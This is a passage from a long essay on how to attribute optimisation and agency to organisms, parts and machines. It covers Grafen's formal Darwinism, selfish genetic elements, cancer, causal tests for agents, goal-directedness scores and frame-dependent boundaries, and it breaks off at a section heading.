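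In his earlier papers, Grafen avoided the problem by counting hypothetical genes as well as actual ones. If a harmless mutation happened to exist only in the survivors, it would become more common, so there is still "scope" for natural selection. Okasha and Paternotte think this reading is reasonable and that the link needs it. But it makes the links a weaker defence of optimisation, because they hold in a population where half the young die every generation and natural selection never improves the situation.

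The choice also affects which groups qualify. Okasha and Paternotte found that whether the clearest case of group adaptation is clonal groups or groups whose members have equal expected reproduction depends on whether we use Grafen's earlier definition or the one he used with Gardner. Genetically identical members can still reproduce at different rates, which matters when asking what would happen to a mutation in one of them. Okasha and Paternotte don't choose between the definitions, but they show that contextual analysis can also supply one, although Gardner and Grafen had claimed that Price's between-group term is what drives group adaptation.

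Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, points out that average fitness typically isn't maximised under frequency-dependent natural selection, in which a trait's success depends on how common it is. He doubts that anything closely related to average fitness is maximised either. In the soft selection example, type A takes over completely, but average fitness is 1 both before and after. Grafen can fairly reply that his links concern what each agent can achieve and don't require the average to rise, but this means that a population of optimal agents may not be doing well.

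Birch (2014), in *Has Grafen formalized Darwin?*, asked whether Grafen had achieved his aim of putting Darwin's central argument into mathematics. In a later article, Birch argued that Grafen's results do not establish a biologically significant principle of maximisation. He suggested looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether those conditions held while a particular trait was evolving. This seems the right way to use Grafen's results, since the conditions may have held while an organism's eyes were evolving but not while its sperm were.

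### Genes and cells with other objectives

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha proposed that we can treat something as an agent only if its evolved traits contribute to a single overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose. An organism usually qualifies, since its eyes, liver and legs all help it survive and reproduce. If some of its traits serve one goal at the expense of another, we cannot attribute a single objective to the whole organism.

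An organism is itself a group of genes and a group of cells, so it faces the same problems as a colony. Gardner and Grafen note that an organism's genes normally compete fairly, because each member of a pair has the same chance of getting into an egg or sperm. Its cells are clonal apart from new mutations, because they all descend from one cell.

Driving genes are passed on to more than half of a carrier's offspring. In house mice, a block of genes called the t haplotype can reach 90 per cent or more of a male carrier's offspring, because it impairs sperm that lack it. Mice with two copies often die before birth, and the males that survive are sterile. A driving gene can spread even if it reduces the number of offspring its carriers have. Suppose a carrier has 80 offspring instead of 100, and 90 per cent of them inherit the gene. The gene then reaches 72 offspring, whereas a gene that is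 passed on to half the offspring and doesn't reduce their number would reach 50.

This is a counterexample to the second link, because the gene can spread in a population of optimal mice. Gardner and Grafen exclude such genes by assumption, as they do mutation, because they consider them the exception. The block and the mouse lack unity of purpose here, since the damage to sperm promotes the block's transmission but harms the mouse's reproduction. We should therefore attribute this effect to the block. The mouse's eyes help both the mouse and the block, which can't reproduce if a cat eats its carrier.

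In many flowering plants, mitochondria (the cell structures that release energy from food) can carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen, a condition called cytoplasmic male sterility. A plant usually inherits its mitochondria only through the seed parent, so making pollen doesn't help them spread. Suppose a normal plant produces 100 seeds and fathers another 100 through its pollen, while a plant without pollen saves resources and produces 120 seeds. The mitochondria of the plant without pollen get into 120 offspring instead of 100, so they spread. But a given gene in the cell nucleus reaches only half of a plant's offspring, so it gets into 60 of the 120 instead of 100 of the 200.

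Natural selection therefore favours nuclear genes that restore pollen production, and botanists have found such genes in many species. Plant breeders use both sterility genes and restorer genes to produce hybrid seed, because a plant without pollen can't fertilise itself. The nucleus and the mitochondria conflict because they are inherited differently, not because either breaks a rule of fair competition, as a driving gene does. Pollen usually passes on nuclear genes but not mitochondrial ones, so making more of it benefits only the nuclear genes. Roots and leaves benefit both sets of genes, so the plant has unity of purpose for those parts but not for its pollen. The question of what the whole plant maximises when it makes pollen may therefore have no answer, even though we can say what each set of genes would gain.

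**Cancer.** A liver cell normally divides when the liver needs more cells. If mutations allow it to divide without restraint, its descendants can outnumber their neighbours, and further mutations may let some divide even faster. Chemotherapy can kill the sensitive cells and leave resistant ones to multiply. Price's method applies directly, with bodies as the groups and cells as the members. Natural selection within a body favours the cancerous cells, while selection between bodies favours bodies that suppress such cells.

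Cancer is a failure of clonality, but it isn't evidence that healthy organisms lack unity of purpose, because most bodies suppress most potentially cancerous cells for decades. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, while humans have one. Elephants descend from smaller animals that were already organisms, so the extra copies are plausibly an adaptation of the whole animal. This suggests a limit to Gardner and Grafen's claim about policing. A group needs some control of conflict before it can have adaptations, but later improvements in that control can themselves be adaptations of the group.

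A tumour is a poor candidate for an agent in its own right. Its cells compete with one another as well as with the rest of the body, and it normally dies with the patient, so its adaptations have only a few years to accumulate. A few cancers have escaped this limit by spreading between animals. Tasmanian devils pass living tumour cells to one another when they bite, and a similar cancer has spread among dogs for thousands of years. These cancers have outlived the animals in which they arose, and natural selection now acts on them much as it acts on parasites.

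## Testing whether a part would adapt if its effects changed

If thick fur began to harm squirrels, natural selection would favour thinner fur. A bottle cap can't adapt in this way. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition based on this sort of difference, in which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions began to have different consequences. A policy is a rule that connects what a system detects to what it does, such as "turn the heater on below 20 degrees".

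One of their examples is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably change its price. Another is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow very well, but its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so they don't count it as an agent.

Counterfactual adaptation means that a system would behave differently if the effects of its outputs changed and it could detect the change. The definition requires detection because even a well-run firm can't respond to a change it has no way of discovering. In the removal test we take a part away and observe the result, whereas in the adaptation test we leave the part in place, change the effects of its behaviour, and check whether the behaviour changes.

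### A mouse on ice

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

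0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

where the second term covers the times when the mouse slips to the left and the cheese happens to be there. Choosing left succeeds only 30 per cent of the time.

A causal graph represents a situation like this as variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second if we held all the others fixed. Here the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese.

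This graph leaves out why the mouse goes right, which is that the cheese is usually there. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which fixes how the first variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is the probability of slipping, the mechanism for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy. A graph that includes these extra variables is a mechanised causal graph, and it can have arrows between mechanisms. In this example, arrows lead to the policy from both of the other mechanisms, because changing either can reverse the better choice:

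| Chance of slipping | Chance that cheese is on the right | Choosing right succeeds | Choosing left succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

Smaller changes may not alter the behaviour. If the cheese is on the right 60 per cent of the time and the ice is as it was at first, choosing the right side still succeeds 55 per cent of the time, so even an ideal mouse would keep choosing it. A single experiment in which the behaviour stays the same therefore doesn't show that a system can't adapt.

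The mouse also has to be able to learn about the change. One way is to repeat the game many times under the new conditions and record what the mouse does once its behaviour has settled. Moving the cheese in a single game, after the mouse has learned its policy, changes what the mouse gets but gives it no chance to adapt.

### Finding decisions and their objectives

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure for working out which variables are decisions and which are utilities, meaning the outcomes that the decisions are for:

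1. Hold all the variables fixed except two, change one of the two and see whether the other responds. Doing this for every pair, including the mechanisms, reveals all the arrows.
2. Check each arrow from one mechanism to another. Call the variables that they govern W and V. The arrow is "terminal" if V's mechanism still responds when W no longer affects anything further on, and stops responding when V no longer affects anything.
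3. For each terminal arrow, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The first half of the check separates what the mouse pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it ends up. An ideal mouse would then ignore changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. The mouse does respond to where the cheese usually is, and getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so getting the cheese is its utility.

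The second half excludes responses that don't depend on effects. Suppose a machine salts the ice whenever the cheese is usually on the left. The chance of slipping then depends on where the cheese usually is, but it would do so even if the mouse's position had no effect on anything, so the position is not a decision.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies every decision, utility and agent correctly if five assumptions hold:

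1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form a single connected group, separate from every other agent's group.
2. After any change, agents choose the best policy available, given what the others do.
3. If two policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.
5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like.

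The theorem assumes that a system has decisions and utilities, and shows that the right experiments would recover them. It doesn't show that a real mouse or liver has any. The fourth assumption comes close to restating the definition, and the second is very hard for an animal to satisfy. Under weaker conditions, the procedure can still find decisions, but it may also mislabel other things as decisions.

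The first assumption excludes some ordinary cases. If a person and a robot work towards the same utility, the procedure treats all their decisions as those of one agent. That might describe two cells in the same body well, but the procedure can't distinguish one agent with two hands from two agents who want the same thing. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) instead assesses groups by whether treating the group as a single agent helps to predict what it does.

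The procedure gives a more useful answer for a common type of learning program with two parts, a critic that predicts how much reward each action would bring and an actor that picks the action the critic rates highest. The procedure identifies both parts as agents. The actor's utility is the critic's rating, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions, so neither has the reward itself as its utility. A coarser graph of the same program has a single agent that acts to get the reward, and Kenton and colleagues accept both graphs as accurate. The parts' objectives differ from the whole's, as with the senders and the link on the internet.

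### Changed inputs and changed consequences

A thermostat that runs the heater for longer on a cold night has not adapted, because it is following the same policy with a different input. Kenton and colleagues propose testing for adaptation by making the heater cool the room instead. The thermostat still switches the heater on at 18 degrees and leaves it on as the room gets colder, so it fails the test.

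The thermostat and its designers, taken together, pass the test, because the designers would have wired the switch the other way round if they had known that the heater would cool.

The usefulness of the test depends on which consequence we change. If the heater loses half its power, the thermostat compensates by running it for longer, without any new policy. Reversing the heater's effect is a better test, because a thermostat with a fixed rule would then cool a room that is already too cold. Turning the dial to 23 gives the thermostat a new policy, but this tests its retargetability, since a person chose the new target.

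A system can also pass the test by adapting to only one kind of change. Suppose the manufacturer adds a circuit to the thermostat that waits ten minutes after the heater comes on and swaps the connections if the room has got colder. This thermostat would adapt to a reversed heater, which is enough for the procedure to draw an arrow. But it would cope no better than the old one with a heater that worked only on alternate days. So when we say that something passes, we should also say which changes it can adapt to.

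Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results. Most programs trained this way stop learning when training ends, so they keep following the same policy even if their actions later have different effects. Training again in the new conditions would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

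A system can sometimes adapt without further training if it can read about the change. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked a language model to find its way through small grids. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model picked up the key in all 100 runs. In another, there was no door, so the key was useless, and the model picked it up in only 17 per cent of runs. The key still affected the model's behaviour, though, as 75 per cent of its mistaken moves in the second version were towards the key.

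The model was responding to a changed input, a map without a door, but this doesn't count against it, because any system, including the mouse, can get information about changed consequences only through an input. The test is whether the system uses that input to work out what its own actions will now lead to. When the heater cools the room, the thermostat also receives the relevant input, since its sensor reading falls while the heater is on, but its rule doesn't use this information.

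### The liver

The adaptation test shows that a liver and its owner can optimise for different things. Suppose the government began paying everyone the same amount whether or not they could work, so that health no longer affected income. Many people would change how they spent their days, but their livers would go on clearing toxins as before, so the livers weren't clearing toxins for the sake of income.

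It is harder to say what would happen if the liver's enzymes had different effects. Liver cells make cholesterol using an enzyme that statin drugs block. When the cells run short of cholesterol, they make more of the enzyme and more of the receptors that take cholesterol out of the blood. A thermostat does much the same when it keeps a weak heater on for longer, so this response doesn't show that the cells can detect that the enzyme isn't working. If the enzyme instead began to destroy cholesterol, a cell that was short of cholesterol would presumably still make more of the enzyme, which would make the shortage worse. The liver responds to the state of the blood and of its own cells, but it probably can't change how it responds when its outputs have the opposite effect.

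Natural selection could revise the liver's response to a shortage. If the enzyme destroyed cholesterol in every later generation, animals that made less of the enzyme during a shortage would tend to leave more offspring. So the liver and the process that created it pass the test together, as the thermostat and its own creator do. Income still isn't the objective, because if it stopped affecting reproduction, natural selection would no longer respond to changes in how health affects income. Health isn't the utility either, because natural selection favours healthy livers only as long as health helps animals to reproduce.

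Germinal centres, where the body improves its antibodies, do better on this test by themselves. A mutation that makes an antibody bind more tightly to one virus may be useless against another. When the body is responding to the second virus, B cells with that mutation get no extra help, and the germinal centre keeps different B cells. Selection processes therefore have an advantage over controllers that follow a fixed rule.

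### When the credit moves to the creation process

Kenton and colleagues regard it as an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, though they admit that having to consider this process may seem inconvenient. The insight applies well to a bottle cap.

The test works less well for a thermostat, which goes on correcting disturbances long after its designers have finished. An attribution should stay the same when we redraw the system's outer boundary, but this one moves from the thermostat on the wall to its designers in a factory. It moves no further, though, because the designers can adapt by themselves, without their teachers or parents.

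A part that fails the test may still optimise. Kenton and colleagues set out to define agents, and they say that only a system that would adapt if its effects changed can be trying to influence something systematically. That may be true of trying, but a thermostat can regulate a room's temperature without trying to. The test is therefore better at showing that a part pursues an objective than at showing that it doesn't regulate anything. The result also depends on which variables we put in the graph, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) emphasises.

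### Does adapting require a model of the world?

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition and adds that an agent must have a model of how actions relate to outcomes. The thermostat with the extra circuit hardly has such a model, but it adapts to only one change. A system that adapts to enough different changes may need one.

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that if a system chooses well under a large enough range of changes to its environment, we can reconstruct the environment's causal graph and its probabilities from the system's choices alone. Suppose a gambler bets on which side some cheese will be on, knowing that somebody will move it to the left with probability m. Without interference, it is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so its chance of being there is 0.9 × (1 − m). A good gambler switches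 to betting on the left when m passes 4/9, because the chance then falls below a half. Anyone who sees the switch at 4/9 can work out the 0.9, so the gambler's policy must have contained that information.

If the choices are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as bets and predictions, so it doesn't apply to the mouse, a thermostat or a liver. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues more broadly that goal-directed agents must acquire world models to behave flexibly.

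### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The adaptation test gives only a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a score instead, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. A system scores highly for a goal if we can predict its behaviour much better by assuming that it pursues the goal than by guessing at random.

In the paper's example there is no ice, and the mouse can tell whether the cheese is on its left or its right. We first imagine a range of model mice, from completely random to perfect, which choose each action with a probability proportional to

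exp(β × expected utility)

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random. For any given rate of success, this formula describes the most random mouse that could achieve it, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. We then find the model mouse that best predicts the real one:

score = average log probability under the best model − average log probability under random guessing

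If the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model mouse does so too. With natural logarithms, its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, which is one bit, and so does a mouse that always runs away, because the score measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, whether it is very good or very bad.

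The score is zero for any goal that the system can't affect, but this doesn't exclude the bottle cap. If we list two possibilities, that the cap seals the bottle and that it doesn't, the cap always does the one that keeps the water in, so it scores 0.69, as much as the perfect mouse. A liver that could either work or fail would likewise score 0.69 for income. If we list only what an ordinary cap can do, there is a single possibility and the cap scores zero.

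The score depends only on how a system behaves in the conditions it actually meets. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that looking at behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones. A thermostat shows how this could work. With a normal heater, it always makes the better choice between on and off for reaching 20 degrees, so it scores 0.69 for each choice. With a heater that cools, it always makes the worse choice and again scores 0.69. But if we pool equal numbers of choices from both conditions, no single value of β predicts them better than chance, and the score falls to zero. The pooled score would stay at 0.69 if the thermostat had learned to reverse its switch when the heater cools.

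The measure does help rank objectives along a causal chain. Suppose the liver affects income only through health, so that once we know a person's health, knowing about their liver doesn't help us predict their income. Then the liver's score for health must be at least as high as its score for income. This is a precise version of the argument from mediation, and it has the same weakness. The liver's score for the state of the blood may be higher still, and any system with a completely predictable policy gets the maximum score for its own outputs.

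We can also credit a system with too narrow a goal. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal on a small grid beside a cliff, and the experimenters widened the goal from one square to four. The agent's score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 because more policies now did well. When the experimenters searched for the goal that best predicted its behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its goal seemed to include only those.

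### Skill, company and the grain of a goal

A system may do badly at a task because it lacks the goal or because it lacks the skill to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a model's performance with the best it could have done if it fully used its abilities. Matching that best scores 1, and random performance scores 0. A model that measures blocks badly won't build the tallest possible tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows. To apply this measure to a liver, we would first have to decide which of its abilities it could have used differently.

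Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure is objective. Some of their counterexamples aren't very damaging. In one, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so random behaviour can't be distinguished from the best way of getting there. But if every policy does equally well, the measure's only model of the mouse is one that behaves randomly, so the entropy-based score is zero, as it should be.

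The example of two mice raises a more serious problem. The entropy-based measure treats a single system as the agent and everything else as a fixed environment. But if one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a bad nose, and the first may be reasoning about the second in the same way. Some methods allow for this mutual adjustment, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The parts of a body or a colony adjust to one another all the time, which makes them hard to score one by one.

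Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what exactly the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all of these goals predict the same path through a maze with one piece of cheese. We could tell some of these goals apart by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse first, which again changes what its choices lead to. But we can always describe the goal more finely than our experiments can test. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a particular model fits the mouse, not a property the mouse has regardless of the model.

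## How the answer depends on boundaries and descriptions

To test whether a system pursues a goal, we must first decide where its boundary lies, which variables to measure and what counts as a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* calls a set of such choices a reference frame and argues that a system is an agent only relative to a frame. We must make the same choices to say that a system optimises. If the argument is right, whether a thermostat regulates a room may depend on the frame, just as whether a train is moving depends on whether the observer is on the platform or in the carriage.

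The argument starts from a definition that it takes mainly from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. On this definition, an agent has four properties:

1. Individuality: a boundary separates it from its surroundings.
2. Source of action: its actions originate in it.
3. Normativity: goals or norms regulate how it deals with its surroundings.
4. Adaptivity: it uses what it detects to steer towards those goals.

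We have to make a choice before we can decide whether a system has any of these properties, and the paper calls each such choice arbitrary. Because an agent needs all four properties, agency depends on these choices too. The argument is weak where it infers that a choice is arbitrary because we have to make it. A suitcase's weight isn't arbitrary just because we have to choose whether to empty the suitcase before weighing it.

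### Where the agent ends

The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the problem of boundaries with a person holding a stick. The stick works much like a longer arm if she grips it firmly to feel her way across a dark room, but it is an object she is examining if she holds it loosely and runs her fingers along it. The boundary may also shift as she gets better at using the stick. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between an agent's actions and its observations can change as its control and understanding grow.

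But the two cases differ in ways that anyone can check. In the dark room, a bump at the tip of the stick changes where she steps next, so we have a good reason to include the stick when explaining how she avoids the furniture.

Moving a boundary can also change which behaviour counts as best. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play video games from screen images. The program shrinks each image before using it, and the same code runs whether we treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game.

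In a game adapted from one of Jiang's examples, with invented numbers, a prize is behind one of two doors. The program's early moves can raise the chance that the prize is behind the left door from 50 to 90 per cent, and then the program picks a door. The full image shows where the prize is, but the shrunken image doesn't.

| We count the shrinking as part of | Best policy | Best chance of winning | Program's own chance |
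|---|---|---|---|
| The game | Make the helpful moves, then pick left | 90% | 90% |
| The program | Pick the door with the prize | 100% | 90% |

If the program makes the helpful moves and picks left, it plays perfectly under one boundary and imperfectly under the other. The difference matters in practice if the program learns by copying an expert. An expert who sees the full image wins every time and has no reason to make the helpful moves, so the program can't learn those moves from the expert.

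Jiang lists the optimal policy and its value among the quantities that depend on the boundary. A policy is optimal relative to a set of alternatives, and the boundary determines that set. The average return of a fixed policy does not depend on the boundary, so the last column is the same in both rows.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* says its case doesn't rest on individuality alone, and acknowledges that we may be talking about a different agent each time we move the boundary. That view is the right one for attribution. The woman and the woman with her stick are two candidates, and we can ask whether each one does the optimising.

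### Causes, goals and adaptation

When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball, so the wall is a poor candidate for the source of the movement, even though we could describe falling as something the wall does. When a bird flaps its wings, the movement comes from the bird. The paper uses the causal test of Kenton and colleagues to show that such judgements depend on a frame, because the test's result depends on which variables we put in the graph.

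Once we have chosen the variables, though, we can measure how far an action comes from within. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) did this in *When is an action caused from within?* for simulated agents that had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Each agent had at most eight on/off nodes: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes. The agents evolved for 30,000 generations. For each movement, Juel and colleagues worked out which sensors and hidden nodes had directly caused it, and how strongly.

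Agents with only one sensor needed more memory to do the same task. Hidden nodes accounted for a larger share of the direct causes of their movements than in agents with two sensors. (In only 11 of the 50 one-sensor populations did the agents succeed in at least 80 per cent of trials, and the comparison uses those.)

The result depends on where we draw the boundary between internal and external causes. The method treats a sensor as an external cause because the environment drives it, although the sensor is part of the agent. If we counted sensors as internal, all the direct causes of every movement would be internal, so both kinds of agent would score 100 per cent and the scores would no longer reflect a real difference in how they work.

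The paper's argument about goals is stronger. We can describe any system as if it had a goal, for example by saying that a rock's goal is to roll downhill. Methods that infer a system's rewards from its behaviour have a similar problem. If every outcome has zero reward, all behaviour is equally good, so that hypothesis fits whatever the system does.

We can still reject some of these goals for good reasons. The hypothesis that a system values nothing fits any behaviour because it makes no predictions. The paper also notes that behaviour leaves the goal open "without intervention", and interventions can narrow it down. For example, if someone painted the rock to look like a loaf of bread, the rock would not restore its original appearance.

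The paper cites the control theorist Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it is adaptive to. A thermostat adapts to a cold night if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in its rule counts. Each definition gives a definite answer. Saying that a system is adaptive is incomplete in the same way as saying that the liver optimises, which can't be judged without a stated objective.

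So the four premises show that attributions have missing parts that someone must fill in, but not that every way of filling them in is equally good.

### Is it only a matter of perspective?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They prefer to classify systems by how they process information. Class I systems turn inputs directly into outputs and have no memory. Class II systems have internal states, so past inputs matter, but their rules never change. In Class III systems, the rules themselves change through the system's own activity. Being in Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

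Kagan and colleagues' classes also seem to depend on a frame. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, but engineers use both names for controllers that are either fully on or fully off. The difference may be memory. Many thermostats have a gap between their two thresholds, so that the heater comes on below 19 degrees and goes off above 21. Between those temperatures, the switch stays as it was, so the present temperature isn't enough to predict its position. But if we count the switch's last position as an input, the rule needs no memory and the thermostat moves to Class I.

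A better reply to the objection is that a quantity can depend on a frame and still be objective. If a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train travels at 30, her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are objective, because we can convert one into the other by adding or subtracting the train's velocity. Observers on the train and beside the track will also agree that she reaches the restaurant car, 20 metres ahead of her, in 20 seconds.

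*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* has no such rule for converting between frames. It leaves a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof of its main claim, to later work. Until someone supplies such rules, we can only hope that the comparison with velocity holds. With a useful set of rules, we could work out how an attribution changes when we move a boundary, and which findings stay the same. In Jiang's two-door game, for example, the program wins 90 per cent of the time wherever we draw the boundary.

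### Moving choices across the boundary

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* criticises older models of agency for assuming one way of dividing up the world and not allowing a switch to another. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, developed Cartesian frames to make such switches possible. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair of options. In an example from *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), an agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and the environment is either rainy or sunny, so there are four possible worlds.

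We can also describe the worlds more coarsely. If we record only whether the agent gets wet, three of the four worlds become the same. If we record only the day of the week, carrying the umbrella and leaving it at home have the same result, so under the theory they are a single option and the agent has nothing to choose between.

In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) work through a similar case in which someone may ask for chocolate. The case starts with four environments, which differ in which fruit is on offer and whether there is chocolate. If only the person's enjoyment matters, and they enjoy apples and oranges equally, the four environments reduce to two.

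To see what happens when the boundary moves, take a room with a heater and a window. The numbers are temperatures:

| | Window open | Window closed |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 15 | 20 |
| Heater off | 5 | 10 |

If the switch is the agent, its options are the two rows, and the window belongs to the environment. Neither row guarantees 20 degrees. If the switch and the person at the window together count as one agent, the household, that agent has four options, one of which guarantees 20 degrees. So "the agent can ensure 20 degrees" is false in the first frame and true in the second, because the choice about the window has moved from the environment into the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues call this internalising the choice, and the reverse externalising it.

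The switch is a subagent of the household. In general, a smaller agent is a subagent of a larger one if we can describe its situation in two steps:

1. The smaller agent's choice, together with the rest of the team's, determines which option the larger agent takes.
2. That option, together with the larger agent's environment, determines the resulting world.

*Subagents of Cartesian Frames* describes the same world with two frames, one in which the agent is a football player and one in which the agent is the player's team. In the player's frame, the environment includes the rest of the team as well as everything outside the team.

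An agent that gives up some of its options also counts as a subagent of its former self. For example, if the household resolves never to open the window, it has two options left. According to *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, an agent that commits itself in this way has fewer options, while a member of a team has less refined ones. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that every case of subagency combines the two. The larger agent first commits itself to some of its options, and the smaller agent then acts as a member of the committed team. They also proved that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent of the whole.

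These rules are as exact as the rules for adding velocities. They also help us preserve an attribution when we redraw the outer boundary. If we widen the agent to include the household and then the power company, we can recover the switch's own frame by moving the other choices back into the environment.

However, the rules specify how two frames are related, not which one to use. The theory assumes that an agent can freely choose among its options, so it allows us to give a bottle cap the options "on" and "off". In the door closer that Willems described, signals have no clear direction, so it isn't obvious which variables to treat as the agent's choices. The 2021 paper also leaves probabilities and most of the theory of utility for later work, so a frame records what an agent can bring about but not what it is optimising for.

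### Looking for boundaries in the dynamics

Some researchers try to find a system's boundaries from how it changes over time. In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2020), David Krakauer and colleagues proposed that an individual is something that carries information from its past into its future. One of their measures is how many bits a thing's present state gives about its next state. Another counts only the bits that the surroundings don't already supply, and resembles the measure of duality that one of Flint's readers suggested.

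Suppose a thermostat's switch is on half the time and keeps its position from one minute to the next 90 per cent of the time. Its present position gives about 0.53 bits of information about its next one. But if the temperature alone determines the next position, the present position adds nothing for someone who knows the temperature, so a measure that takes the temperature as known gives the switch a score of zero.

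A thermostat with a gap between its thresholds scores higher on the stricter measure. If the temperature is in the gap half the time, and the heater is equally likely to be on or off during that time, the thermostat scores 0.5 bits. But a brick can also score highly, and widening the gap can raise a thermostat's score without improving its temperature control.

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looks for patterns across both space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. To score a pattern, one divides it into parts and compares the probability of the whole with the product of the parts' probabilities:

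score = log₂ (probability of whole ÷ product of probabilities of parts)

The final score is the lowest score from any division. For example, if two cells are each alive half the time and both alive 40 per cent of the time, the pattern of two live cells scores log₂ (0.4 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.68 bits. If the cells were independent, the pattern would score zero. The idea fits living things, because half an animal is much rarer than a whole one. But Biehl points out that soap bubbles also qualify, so something can meet this criterion without being an agent.

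A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a system from the rest, in the sense that once we know the blanket's state, we learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. In a heated room, the sensor and the heater could form a blanket around the switch, since the air affects the switch only through the sensor and the switch affects the air only through the heater.

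The neuroscientist Karl Friston made these blankets central to his free energy principle, another example of as-if optimisation. The principle holds that, under certain assumptions, we can describe a system that maintains itself over time as if it minimised a quantity called variational free energy. Roughly, this quantity is high when the system's implicit model predicts its sensory inputs badly or is needlessly complicated.

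de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, applies the principle to robots and asks when several agents can count as one. His example is a team of football robots. He argues that we can describe coupled agents of this kind as a single larger agent of the same kind, provided that two sorts of condition hold. One concerns how the agents are coupled, and robots that ignored one another would presumably fail it. The other concerns coarse-graining, meaning which details we drop when we describe the whole. For a football team, we might keep the formation and drop the angle of each robot's knee. If the conditions hold, attributing optimisation to each player is compatible with attributing it to the team.

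Still, a Markov blanket is weak evidence of a real boundary. Every variable in a causal graph has one, consisting of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Even the temperature of a single brick in the wall has one. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish the blanket as a statistical feature of a model from the blanket as a physical boundary in the world, and argue that the first doesn't imply the second without further assumptions.

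The Markov blanket around the switch also depends on which variables we include in the model. If the afternoon sun heats the switch directly and sometimes makes it stick, the sensor and heater no longer screen it off, and we have to add another variable to the blanket.

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, report criticism that blankets may not suit open systems with porous or short-lived boundaries. A liver is an open system because blood constantly flows through it. Biehl raises a separate problem about identity over time. If two gliders collide in the Game of Life and one comes out, methods that pick out structures one moment at a time may not determine which of the two it is. He thinks Friston's blankets, as formulated in 2013, also have this problem.

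### Choosing the description that explains most

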